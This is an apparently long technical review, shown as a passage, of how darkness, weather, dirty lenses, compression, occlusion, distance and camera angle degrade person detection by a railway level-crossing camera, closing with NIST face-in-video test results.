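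They also estimate the number of photons that reach each pixel as N = kD²(p/f)²TE. E is the illuminance, the light falling on the scene, in lux. For green pixels, k is 1.654 × 10^14 photons per second per square metre per lux. The formula assumes a mid-grey surface and a lens and sensor that lose no light, so a real camera collects less. For the crossing camera, it gives 372 photons per second per lux. Suppose the floodlight provides 10 lux on the track and the read noise is 5 electrons.

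| Exposure time | Cyclist's smear at 40 m | Photons per pixel | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 8.8 pixels | 123 | 10 |
| 15 ms | 4.0 pixels | 56 | 6 |
| 5 ms | 1.3 pixels | 19 | 3 |

No setting gives both a sharp image of the cyclist and an acceptable SNR. Raising the gain helps little because it amplifies the noise along with the signal. A wider aperture admits more light but narrows the range of distances in focus, as the camera simulator *DiffPhysCam* (2025) shows. The railway could also install brighter lamps. It would need at least 65 lux on the track to reach an SNR of 10 with a 5 ms exposure.

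Automatic exposure can make the wrong choice here. *JOCA* (2025) optimises a camera's design and settings for object detection. In noisy scenes, a rival method lengthened the exposure to reduce noise and lost accuracy to motion blur. JOCA instead shortened the exposure, raised the gain and chose larger pixels. Larger pixels would also help the crossing camera at night, but fewer of them would cover a person at 80 m.

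Noise hides small differences in brightness, such as that between a dark coat and the stones, so it mostly causes missed people. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 500 brightly lit people from raw photographs, which contain unprocessed sensor values. Electrons were removed at random, as real darkness would do. The average precision of a Cascade R-CNN detector, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, fell from 30 percent at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10 percent or less at 10 electrons. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody. The crossing camera's 19 photons at 5 ms fall within the range of steep losses. The test did not raise the gain, so the images were darker as well as noisier, and the result overstates the effect of noise alone.

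On the unaltered photographs, by contrast, accuracy was roughly constant at every light level. But fewer than 100 of the people in them were captured at under 100 electrons per pixel, which is too few to show that a detector works in the dark.

Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, came closer to isolating noise. They measured a real camera's noise at several gain settings, added it to 41,000 synthetic road scenes, and trained 80 small YOLOv8n detectors to find road signs and traffic lights. Accuracy did not fall at gains up to 40 decibels (dB), an amplification of 100 times, but it did at 48 dB. The experiment may understate the harm from noise, because they covered the lens for the measurement and so captured read noise but not shot noise. They also tested each detector at the noise level of its training images.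 The results therefore show that the noisy images still contained enough information for detection, but they don't show whether a detector trained on clean images could use it.

### Darkness, overexposure, glare and flicker

Feng and Zhou darkened six of their brighter test sequences by up to seven stops, each of which halves the light, and added shot noise, read noise and an automatic gain of up to 16 times. YOLOv8x kept 87 percent of its average precision at three stops, 36 percent at six and 18 percent at seven. Accuracy fell little until the gain reached its limit at four stops. The real low-light recordings were 6.7 stops darker than the well-lit ones, yet the detector kept 54 percent of its well-lit score on them. Feng and Zhou think this is because the real camera had more room to adjust its exposure and because lamps and headlights lit parts of the scenes.

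The results for people are worse. In low light, YOLOv8x found 38 percent of all people but only 3 percent of those who covered less than 32 × 32 pixels, as everyone more than about 40 m from the crossing camera does. These figures count only detections with a confidence of at least 0.3. YOLOv8x tends to assign low confidence, so a lower threshold would find more people but also produce more false alarms. A detector that used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, found 69 percent of all people and 30 percent of those below 32 × 32 pixels. A railway that cannot install enough lighting could consider adding an event camera.

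Brightening dark images in software does not reliably improve detection. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) applied one enhancement method to four detectors. At dusk, the method lowered all four detectors' scores by 16 to 31 percent. At night, it helped RT-DETR and YOLOv12n but harmed Faster R-CNN except in the deepest darkness.

Overexposure occurs when a pixel collects more electrons than it can hold. Feng and Zhou assume a capacity of 10,000 electrons. In sunshine of 50,000 lux, a mid-grey surface would fill such a pixel on the crossing camera in about half a millisecond. The camera needs very short exposures in bright sun, which also remove nearly all motion blur. A frame that contains both sun and deep shade is harder to expose. With read noise of 5 electrons, the largest signal is only 2,000 times the noise, a dynamic range of 66 dB. An exposure set for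 a person in the sun may leave a person in the cabinet's shadow indistinguishable from noise. Setting it for the shadow clips the sunlit person's pixels to pure white, and software cannot recover the lost detail.

When the light changes suddenly, a camera's automatic exposure takes time to adjust. In Feng and Zhou's simulation of a vehicle leaving a tunnel, 35 percent of the colour camera's pixels clipped as the exit filled the view, and YOLOv8x found none of the three labelled vehicles. The exposure recovered about 0.4 seconds later. A train's headlamp coming into view at the crossing could have the same effect, and a delay of that length would last about ten frames.

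The real overexposed frames in their data are a weaker test, because most of them show a bright sky with the objects still visible. YOLOv8x scored 24 on these frames and 40 on well-lit ones, but a version not trained on Feng and Zhou's recordings scored 38 on both. The loss therefore probably came from training on few overexposed frames rather than from missing information.

Glare is strong light that scatters inside the lens and spreads a veil over the image. Suppose a person has a brightness of 60 against a background of 80, and the headlamps of a waiting car add 80 to both. The difference is still 20, but it has dropped from 25 to 12.5 percent of the background. If the automatic exposure then halves the light, the difference shrinks to 10. Bright reflections can also look like objects, so glare may cause false alarms as well as misses.

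Lamps on mains electricity can flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 times a second in much of the world. A 33 ms exposure averages the light over about three flickers, but a 5 ms exposure covers only half of one. If the light varies smoothly and drops to zero in each cycle, the brightest 5 ms frame collects 4.5 times as much light as the darkest. At 25 frames a second, successive frames are exactly four flickers apart, so their brightness would drift slowly as the mains frequency wanders, and the camera could record many dark frames in a row.

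Lights that flash more slowly are a separate hazard. *PaniCar* (2025) found that a car's flashing emergency lights make detectors' confidence fluctuate. For the Faster R-CNN detector, the fluctuations grew as the exposure time increased from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second. Level crossings also have flashing warning lights, which operate when a person on the track is in most danger.

### Fog, rain and snow

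Fog weakens the light from an object and scatters other light into the camera. The standard model is I = Jt + A(1 − t), where I is the brightness in the image, J is the brightness without fog, and A is the airlight, the daylight or lamplight that the fog scatters towards the camera. The fraction of the object's light that gets through is t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the object and β is a measure of the fog's density. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility.

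At a visibility of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so about 30 percent of the contrast remains at 40 m and 9 percent at 80 m. Take a coat with a brightness of 60, a background of 100 and airlight of 200. At 40 m the camera records 158 and 170, a difference of 12 levels instead of the 40 it would record without fog. At 80 m the difference is under 4. Software could in principle restore the contrast by solving the equation for J, the fog-free brightness, but this multiplies the noise by 1/t, where t is the fraction of contrast that remains. At 80 m that is a factor of 11. The detector misses distant people first.

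Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so realistic synthetic fog requires the depth of every pixel. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compared ways to improve drone detection in fog of several densities, using three sizes of the YOLO11 detector. Detectors trained only on clear images were the least accurate, and their accuracy varied most with fog density. Removing the fog from test images with software improved their accuracy, but not to the level they reached on clear images. Adding foggy images to the training set helped more.

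Raindrops and snowflakes near the lens are large enough to show up individually. A large raindrop, 3 mm across, falls at about 8 m/s. Two metres from the crossing camera, it leaves a streak 176 pixels long in a 33 ms exposure and 27 pixels long in a 5 ms exposure. The drop spends only 0.4 ms in front of each point along the streak, so the streak is faint in the longer exposure and more distinct in the shorter one. At the same distance, a 5 mm snowflake falling at 1 m/s moves only its own width in 5 ms and shows as a nearly solid spot about 3 pixels wide, enough to cover the head of someone 80 m away.

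Farther from the camera, raindrops and snowflakes merge into a haze that acts much like fog. Testers can grade rain by rate in millimetres per hour and haze by visibility. Rain and snow also change the scene. Wet ground reflects headlamps, which can cause false alarms, and lying snow turns a background of dark stones white, which makes a dark coat easier to see and a white one harder.

### Dirty lenses, compression and processing faults

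Dirt on the protective window is far out of focus, so its effect depends on the width of the aperture. With a 2 mm aperture, light from a distant point crosses the window as a beam 2 mm wide. A 1 mm speck blocks at most a quarter of the beam and leaves a faint grey patch, while a 4 mm blob of mud can block all of it. If the window is 10 mm in front of the aperture, the blob completely hides a strip 0.2 radians wide, or 8 m at a distance of 40 m. A water drop of the same size lets light through but bends it, so the affected part of the image becomes a smeared mixture of its surroundings.

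If the window in front of the camera is dirty, the software will miss people in the same part of every frame until someone cleans it. A miss rate averaged over the whole image can hide this, so the tester should also report results by position in the image.

Compression discards detail that people rarely notice. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily, often to zero. A person 80 m from the crossing camera is 28 pixels high and 8 wide, which is the area of only three and a half blocks, so rounding can erase the legs or turn the whole figure into a few flat squares.

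Video is usually specified by its data rate. At 2 megabits per second, 25 frames a second and 1920 by 1080 pixels, the encoder has an average of 0.04 bits per pixel, or about 9 bits per frame for that distant person. Encoders save bits on parts of the scene that do not change, so a moving person gets more than this average. But noise changes in every frame, so it uses bits that could have encoded the person. Compression therefore does more damage at night, when images are noisier.

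Faults in the camera's processing can look like other degradations. Becker and colleagues include eight such faults in their detection benchmark, among them faulty white balance and an incorrect black level. The black level is the value that the processor subtracts because the sensor gives a small signal even in the dark. If the processor subtracts too much, a dark coat and the dark stones both become zero and the coat's outline vanishes, as it would if the floodlight had failed.

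A laboratory can measure many of these properties without running a detector. *12+ Image Quality Attributes that Impact Computer Vision* (Henkart, 2022), a presentation by the founder of a lens supplier, pairs them with international standards.

| Property | Quantity | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Spatial frequency response: how much contrast survives in fine patterns | ISO 12233 |
| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | ISO 15739 |
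| Dynamic range | Ratio of largest to smallest usable signal, in dB | ISO 21550 |
| Stray light | Glare spread function | ISO 18844 |
| Texture lost to noise reduction | Spatial frequency response for texture | ISO 19567 |
| Uneven brightness across the frame | Luminance non-uniformity | ISO 17957 |

For dirt, the presentation gives the number and size of the blemishes. A technician can use such measurements to determine whether a crossing camera has deteriorated since installation, but not how many people its software now misses.

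### Which conditions do the most damage

Real images of bad weather are scarce. One widely used set, Foggy Driving, has only 101 (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes from the BDD100K set and tested them, without further training, on the larger ACDC set. Three were YOLO models, which find objects in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another. The table gives the range of losses among the five, as a percentage of each detector's average precision in clear weather.

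| Condition | Images | Loss, mean of four object types | Loss, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The last column is the relevant one for the crossing. The mean gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, although the night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks suffered the largest losses at night, so these 79 vehicles have a large effect on the mean. For people, night was the worst condition and rain the second worst for all five detectors, and fog did about as much harm as snow or more.

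Night mainly caused missed detections. YOLO11m found 55 percent of people by day and 36 percent at night, while about three quarters of its detections of people were correct in both conditions.

The losses may not be due to weather alone, because the clear images came from different places and cameras. Buses scored higher in fog than in clear weather, but that result is based on 23 examples. The small loss in fog does not show that fog is harmless, and the formula predicts a heavy loss at 80 m if visibility is 100 m.

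*Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* reports a different order of severity, in which light rain did the least damage and heavy rain did the most, more than darkness. Its four detectors kept 90 to 100 percent of their accuracy in light rain, 50 to 70 percent in fog and 24 to 31 percent in heavy rain.

The two studies also differ on which detectors are most robust. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN kept the most accuracy and the transformer-based DETR kept the least. In the road-anomaly tests, RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector, was the most robust and Faster R-CNN the least. DETR's poor result may be due to its training, because it scored only 0.28 on clear images while the other four detectors scored at least 0.56.

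Different detectors tend to lose accuracy in similar ways when tested on the same images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three YOLO versions and RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as mixed corruptions grew stronger.

The order of severity varies more between tasks. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) tested models that label every pixel of an image, many of them on street scenes. The models were robust to noise and blur but not to weather or digital corruptions. *COD10K-C* (2026) found nearly the reverse for models that outline camouflaged animals and objects. The four models kept about 97 percent of their accuracy in synthetic fog, while Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of two of them by 23 and 25 percent. Camouflaged objects differ from their surroundings mainly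 in fine texture, which survives an even loss of contrast, as in fog, but is destroyed by noise.

The order of severity is different again for infrared cameras. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), reducing contrast hurt detection on infrared images particularly badly, probably because they have little contrast to begin with.

The evidence points most strongly to darkness as the worst condition for a colour camera that must find people, with heavy rain close behind. The railway should check this ranking with its own software, at light and rain levels taken from local records, such as the illuminance on the track at night and the heaviest rainfall of the past few years.

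## Occlusion, distance and viewing angle

Software can restore some of the contrast that fog removes, but it cannot recover what an object hides. When the equipment cabinet at the crossing hides a walker's legs, no light from the legs reaches the camera. Software can fill the gap with plausible legs (inpainting), but the result is a guess. *Towards robustness under occlusion for face recognition* (2021) tested inpainting on partly covered faces. Inpainting helped an ordinary classifier, especially when the covered areas were small, but it could not recover the features behind a mask meant to hide people's identity. Distance and viewing angle cause similar losses. A distant person covers too few pixels to show much detail, and a camera high above someone sees mainly the head and shoulders.

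### Measuring occlusion

Occlusion means that something in the scene blocks part of the camera's view of the target. The occlusion ratio is the hidden share of the target, (A_full − A_visible) / A_full, where A_full is the area in pixels that the whole target would cover and A_visible is the area that shows. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, and *Beyond the Visible* (2025), a test of AI models that handle both images and text, use this definition. A tester can measure A_full in a simulator by removing the obstacle and counting the target's pixels, but has to estimate it in a photograph.

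Methods of estimating how much of a pedestrian is hidden differ, as Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*. For the road data set CityPersons, annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing the position of either end if it was hidden. They then compared a box of fixed proportions around this line, which stood for the whole person, with a box around the visible part. Gilroy and colleagues instead use software to find 17 points on the body, such as the knees and wrists. The visible points determine which body parts count as visible, and each part has a fixed share of the body's surface, adapted from a chart doctors use for burns. The head counts for 9 percent and each leg for 18.

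A solid barrier 0.9 m high, directly in front of an adult 1.7 m tall who is 40 m from the crossing camera, would hide 53 percent of the person's height (0.9/1.7). If only the legs count as hidden, it would hide 36 percent of the body surface. A standing adult's hips and wrists are at about the height of the barrier, and if the software marks those as hidden too, the lower torso and forearms bring the total to 63 percent.

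Data sets also divide the occlusion scale differently. A person who is 38 percent hidden has low occlusion in EuroCity Persons, partial occlusion in the video set OVIS and heavy occlusion in CityPersons. A test report should therefore state the occlusion ratio and how the testers estimated it, not only a label such as "heavy occlusion".

Some projects infer occlusion from overlapping bounding boxes, which takes less work. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) counted people as occluded if their box overlapped someone else's, which applied to 30.3 percent of the people in its images. As the paper points out, this method misses people hidden only by objects such as pillars or sofas. At the crossing, it would label a lone trespasser behind the cabinet as fully visible.

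### How much, which part and what hides it

Accuracy usually falls slowly at first and then steeply as more of an object is covered. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a model that estimates which way an object faces. The test covered a growing share of each object's bounding box with a black rectangle. Accuracy was 79.8 percent with nothing covered, 74.8 percent at about 40 percent coverage and 70.8 percent at half, then fell to 44.0 percent at 70 percent coverage and 20.4 percent at 80.

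Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, which tested seven detectors on 820 people who were 0 to 99 percent hidden. The share of people detected generally began to fall markedly once more than half the body was hidden, although for RetinaNet it began to fall at 30 percent. Two fast detectors, SSD and SSDLite, kept finding most people up to 60 percent occlusion, but produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. In one image SSD reported 84 people, only one of whom was real, and it gave that detection 22 percent confidence. A railway that raised the confidence threshold to remove the false alarms would also miss the real person.

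Which part of a pedestrian is hidden may affect detection as much as how much of them is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, each labelled to show which of 17 body points were visible. Hiding a point on the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The barrier at the crossing hides the legs, where occlusion raised the miss rate most.

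However, the comparison does not hold the amount of occlusion constant. A parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides the knees and hips too. The labels also count points hidden by the person's own body, so a hidden nose may mean only that the person is facing away, with nothing blocking the view. Gilroy and colleagues made a fairer comparison by plotting results against occlusion level separately for people with visible and hidden heads. Head visibility made no clear difference for the three detectors they checked. They did not repeat this analysis for the legs.

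The type of obstacle matters too. Most tests paste rectangles over the target because rectangles are easy to make and give an exact occlusion ratio. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) compared pasted obstacles with real ones on images of 23 kinds of object. The best model, a version of the Swin transformer, identified 89.4 percent of unobstructed objects.

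| Obstacle | Correct, up to half hidden | Correct, more than half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects in the scene | 76.0% | 59.7% |
| Pasted pictures of objects | 86.3% | 73.1% |
| Pasted black boxes | 88.2% | 78.9% |

Part of the gap between real obstacles and black boxes comes from other differences between the images. Those with real obstacles could also be smaller or blurrier, whereas the researchers pasted boxes onto images of unobstructed objects. For a comparison with human viewers, they built a subset without small or blurred images. On it, the same model scored 94.0 percent with no occlusion and 77.2 percent with more than half of the object hidden, a loss of 16.8 points, compared with 29.7 on the full set and 10.5 for boxes. Blur and size may therefore explain about two thirds of the gap at high occlusion. When less than half of the object was hidden, real obstacles still lowered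 the score by 10.3 points on the filtered images, while boxes lowered it by 1.2 on the full set.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that models rank in nearly the same order with pasted obstacles as with real ones, so pasted ones are good enough for choosing between models. ViT, an early transformer, was an exception. It came eighth of 14 with real obstacles hiding up to half the object, but last with black boxes, where its accuracy dropped from 80.0 to 36.7 percent. Black boxes can therefore make a model look much worse than it is, as well as better.

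Fences and leaves are harder for models than solid obstacles that hide the same share of an object. At high occlusion ratios, Swin did almost as well as people when solid boxes covered the object, but much worse than people when grids or slanted lines did. Swin analyses an image in patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and Kassaw and colleagues suggest that thin obstacles partly cover nearly every patch, while a large box leaves many patches clear. A pasted rectangle is therefore the wrong test if the crossing's barrier is a row of hanging bars.

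An obstacle's colour can also matter, especially if it resembles the target or the background. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew stripes in identical places on 80 images, using black, a colour taken from the object or a colour taken from the scene. In a quick matching task, people were right 93.0 percent of the time without stripes, 87.4 percent with black ones, 87.1 percent with object-coloured ones and 85.5 percent with scene-coloured ones. Among the three colours, only the difference between black and scene-coloured stripes was statistically significant. Most transformers also did worst with scene colours, by a small margin. Older convolutional networks, which analyse images with small local filters, did worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. A test that uses only black shapes may therefore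 be unfair to older convolutional networks and too easy for most transformers.

A detector's confidence is not a reliable sign of occlusion. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three models on objects in clutter. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of their confident detections were on the right object. The confidence of one model, Grounding DINO, had no correlation with how much of the target was visible.

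*Occlusion for Free* (2026) offers a more promising signal, a score based on the disagreement between two cues to a person's distance in a single image. In pairs of pedestrians from the KITTI road data, the score ranked the heavily occluded one above the fully visible one about 91 percent of the time. The paper's detector missed 27 percent of largely occluded pedestrians and 3 percent of visible ones. Distance could explain some of that difference, since the occluded people were 16.9 m away on average and the visible ones 13.2 m.

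### Pixels on target

Pixels on target is the number of pixels that the target covers in the image, usually measured along its height. For an upright person of height h it is about hf/(dp), where f is the focal length, d the distance and p the pixel size. In the crossing camera's image, an adult 1.7 m tall covers 1.7 × 4 / (40 × 0.003) = 57 pixels at 40 m and 28 at 80 m. A child 1 m tall covers 33 pixels at 40 m and 17 at 80 m. In the two thermal-camera test sets of road data that *Descriptor* (2026) examines, more than 35 percent of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall.

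Security planners express the same idea as pixels per metre. The 2025 edition of IEC's widely used standard *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* defines seven levels of detail. The lowest, a general overview, requires 20 pixels per metre, and telling people from vehicles and animals requires 80. The crossing camera provides 33 pixels per metre at 40 m and 17 at 80 m. But the camera maker Axis notes in *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025) that these levels apply when a human operator interprets the images. They therefore can't be used to predict how many people a detector will miss.

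For that, the railway needs measurements by distance. *SynRailObs* (2025) reports some for obstacles on railway tracks. The average precision of four detectors fell steadily with distance, from 69–74 percent within 15 m to 42–48 percent at 60–75 m. At the test site, obstacles 70 m away were less than 20 pixels tall. Few of the images contained such distant obstacles, so the detectors may have done badly partly because they had few to train on. The railway could check this by shrinking sharp images of people at 20 m to a quarter of their size, or 28 pixels tall, and adding them to the training data. If accuracy on real people at 80 m then improves, the small number of pixels was not the only cause of the errors.

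### Camera angle

Three angles describe a camera's orientation relative to a person. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis and determines whether the image shows the person's front, side or back. Pitch is how far the camera points up or down. Roll is rotation about the line of sight, which tilts the whole image.

Yaw affects detection even when people are in full view. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often missed people who were side-on or had their legs together. Both are true of someone standing still on the track, side-on to the camera.

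The camera is on a 6 m mast, so its downward viewing angle at the crossing varies with distance. The table gives the downward angle to a person's feet, the pixels on target, and the share of an adult's height hidden by a 0.9 m barrier 1 m in front of them.

| Distance | Downward angle | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1 m | Adult hidden by barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 50° | 220 pixels | 120 pixels | 0% |
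| 10 m | 31° | 180 pixels | 100 pixels | 20% |
| 40 m | 9° | 57 pixels | 33 pixels | 45% |
| 80 m | 4° | 28 pixels | 17 pixels | 49% |

Near the mast, the camera looks over the barrier and sees the whole person from an unusual angle. Far away, it sees people almost level, but they appear small and the barrier hides half of each person. At 40 m it hides 77 percent of a child's height, which is well into the range where accuracy collapses in the tests above.

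The height of the mast is therefore a compromise. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) simulated camera positions for a road 40 feet (12 m) wide. The system found the most people, 90.6 percent, with the camera 1.5 m up and pointing steeply down. It did worse above 5 m because people looked smaller. The crossing camera covers a much longer range, and lowering its mast to 3 m would make the barrier hide 40 percent of an adult 10 m away instead of 20 percent.

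Roll removes no detail, so it can test the effect of an unfamiliar view on its own. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) turned three of every twelve photographs sideways before giving the set to models that work out camera positions from several pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, Depth Anything 3's accuracy fell by 0.36 and VGGT's by 0.05. A loose bracket would rarely turn the crossing camera that far, but a person lying across the track looks much like a standing person turned sideways. The railway should test for this because someone who has collapsed cannot get out of the way.

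### Unfamiliar views and lost detail

An odd viewing angle can cause errors either because few such views appeared in training or because the view hides the features that identify the object. Early experiments showed that viewpoint matters but did not always separate these causes. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects in strange poses, and networks often failed to recognise them. ObjectNet, a set of photographs from the same year, shows household objects at unusual rotations, but it also varies the viewpoint and background, so a failure on it could have several causes. Later work, such as *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), uses generative models to search for misleading poses starting from a single picture.

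Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of pose by rendering 51 objects without backgrounds, both upright and rotated. People and models chose between two names for each image. Four of the five pure vision networks were perfect on upright objects, but the best network scored only 70.1 percent on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50. People with unlimited time scored 98.9 percent, so the rotated images contained enough information to identify the objects. The test was harder for networks because about half of the rotated images were ones that another network had got wrong, but the best network scored only 82 percent on the other half. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and text, scored 97.7 percent on all the rotated images, so not every type of model has this weakness.

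Some views hide what is needed to recognize an object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unfamiliar views from accidental ones, in which the camera happens to line up with an object so that its shape disappears, like a painting seen edge-on. In its tests on household products, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, named 40.2 percent correctly from ordinary views, 22.5 percent from unfamiliar views and 0.8 percent from accidental ones.

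Even the last figure overstates the loss of information. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal representation of the images identified 63 percent of objects from accidental views and 90 percent from ordinary ones. The nine models studied largely agreed on which views were ordinary and moderately on which were accidental, but hardly at all on which were unfamiliar. This makes sense if unfamiliarity depends on each model's training, and it means that awkward angles chosen to test one detector may not be hard for another.

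Current models still perform poorly under some changes of viewpoint. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), which tests whether a model can recognise a place, GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same and 31 percent of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more. Guessing would give 25 percent. Its accuracy rose to 55 percent when the wrong answers were less similar to the right one. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models could usually tell that an object had rotated, with 84.2 percent accuracy, but were close to chance at judging how far. Both tests require spatial reasoning that a person detector doesn't need, so they are weak evidence of how often it would miss someone at the crossing.

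The railway can use human viewers the way Ollikka and colleagues did. If viewers given plenty of time find the person in a frame and the software does not, the frame contains enough information, and training on more images from that angle may help. If the viewers cannot find the person either, the railway needs a second camera that sees behind the cabinet, or one closer to the far end of the crossing.

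## People who ignore or avoid the camera

A person's behavior also affects what a camera records of them. Face recognition has the longest record of tests on people who do not pose, because police forces and airports want to identify people in ordinary surveillance video. The crossing camera could not do this, because an adult's eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, which is 2 pixels at a distance of 40 m. In the 2015 round of NIST's video tests, Grother and colleagues measured the best accuracy on faces whose eyes were roughly 20 to 55 pixels apart. The crossing camera would have to be within 4.2 m of a face to reach 20 pixels, but it hangs 6 m above the ground. The railway can still learn from these tests how to score a system when its subjects do not cooperate, and which people the scores leave out.

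### One-to-many search and its two errors

A passport gate compares a traveller's face with one photograph. People in surveillance video do not identify themselves, so the software has to search a gallery, a database of known people, for anyone who resembles the face. This one-to-many search gives each person in the gallery a similarity score and reports those who score at or above a threshold T.

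Hom and colleagues define two error rates for it. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of people in the videos who are in the gallery but whom the software never matches at T or above. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not in the gallery for whom the software reports a match.

Raising T lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR, so a developer can make either number look good on its own. With T at zero, the software reports somebody for every face and misses hardly anyone. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FarSight, a research system that recognises people by face, gait and body shape. On video in which faces were hidden, too small or otherwise unusable, FarSight listed the right person among its 20 best candidates 91 percent of the time. With T set to hold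 the FPIR to 1 percent, FarSight missed 69 percent of people. The 91 percent is the relevant figure for a detective who can look through 20 photographs and already believes the suspect is in the gallery, while the 69 percent is relevant for a camera that raises an alarm by itself.

False positives matter most where few passersby are in the gallery. Grother and colleagues treat 10,000 searches per camera per day as typical for a transport terminal. An FPIR of 1 percent would then produce about 100 false alarms per camera per day. If two wanted people also pass and the software finds both, 98 percent of its alarms are false. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, and reported that the chain's system had generated thousands of false matches.

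A larger gallery makes the problem worse, because a stranger could falsely match anyone in it. If each comparison has a false match probability q, and the comparisons are independent, the FPIR for a gallery of N people is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is one in a million, the FPIR is 0.05 percent for 480 people and 4.7 percent for 48,000. To compensate, the operator has to raise T, which makes the software miss more people. On video from a transport concourse in 2015, the most accurate algorithm missed 20 percent of enrolled people with a gallery of 480 and 35 percent with 48,000, with the threshold set to allow ten false positives in each case.

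### NIST's video tests in 2015 and 2024

NIST ran its Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE) in 2015 and again in 2024. Sixteen developers submitted 36 algorithms to the first round, and eleven submitted 31 to the second. NIST runs each algorithm on video clips that most developers have never seen, and the algorithm searches for matches in a gallery made up mainly of portrait photographs. NIST counts a person as recognised if any one of the algorithm's detections of that person in a clip produces a correct match. It does not score face detection separately.

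The table gives the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved in each scene.

| Scene | People in gallery | Hours of video | False positives allowed | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 0.8 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
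| Photojournalism | 935 | 12 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large in every scene, but the rows are not comparable because NIST allowed a different number of false positives in each. Spread evenly over the footage, the arena's 200 would be one every 40 minutes, and the concourse's 10 would be one every five hours. NIST counted false positives in these scenes instead of calculating an FPIR because nobody knew how many people the 2015 videos contained. The 2015 figure for the gate is also uncertain, because NIST's earlier report gives 18 percent for a gallery of 48,000 and 9 percent for one of 4,800.

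An arbitrary product is unlikely to match the best result in the table. In 2015, even experienced developers' systems had miss rates ranging from 20 to over 90 percent with professional ceiling cameras. Grother and colleagues rank the choice of algorithm as the largest influence on accuracy, followed by camera placement.

Photojournalism remained the hardest scene. Its footage shows celebrities, often with their heads turned far to one side, and the gallery photographs are just as varied. Head angle also affects results in NIST's tests on still photographs. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that a 2026 algorithm from the company Idemia missed 0.05 percent of people in frontal police photographs, 4.74 percent in kiosk images and 7.50 percent in profile photographs.

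The 2015 tests measured how much accuracy depends on getting people to look towards the camera. On a mock aircraft loading bridge, the most accurate algorithm missed 26 percent of people who walked freely past. A screen that showed an agent speaking to them attracted their gaze and cut the miss rate to 10 percent. A screen that showed live video of the walkers cut it only to 20 percent, partly because people waved and pulled faces at it. In a queue at the sports arena, lowering the camera from 2.44 to 1.83 m also reduced one algorithm's miss rate from 63 to 43 percent and the best algorithm's from 15 to 13 percent.

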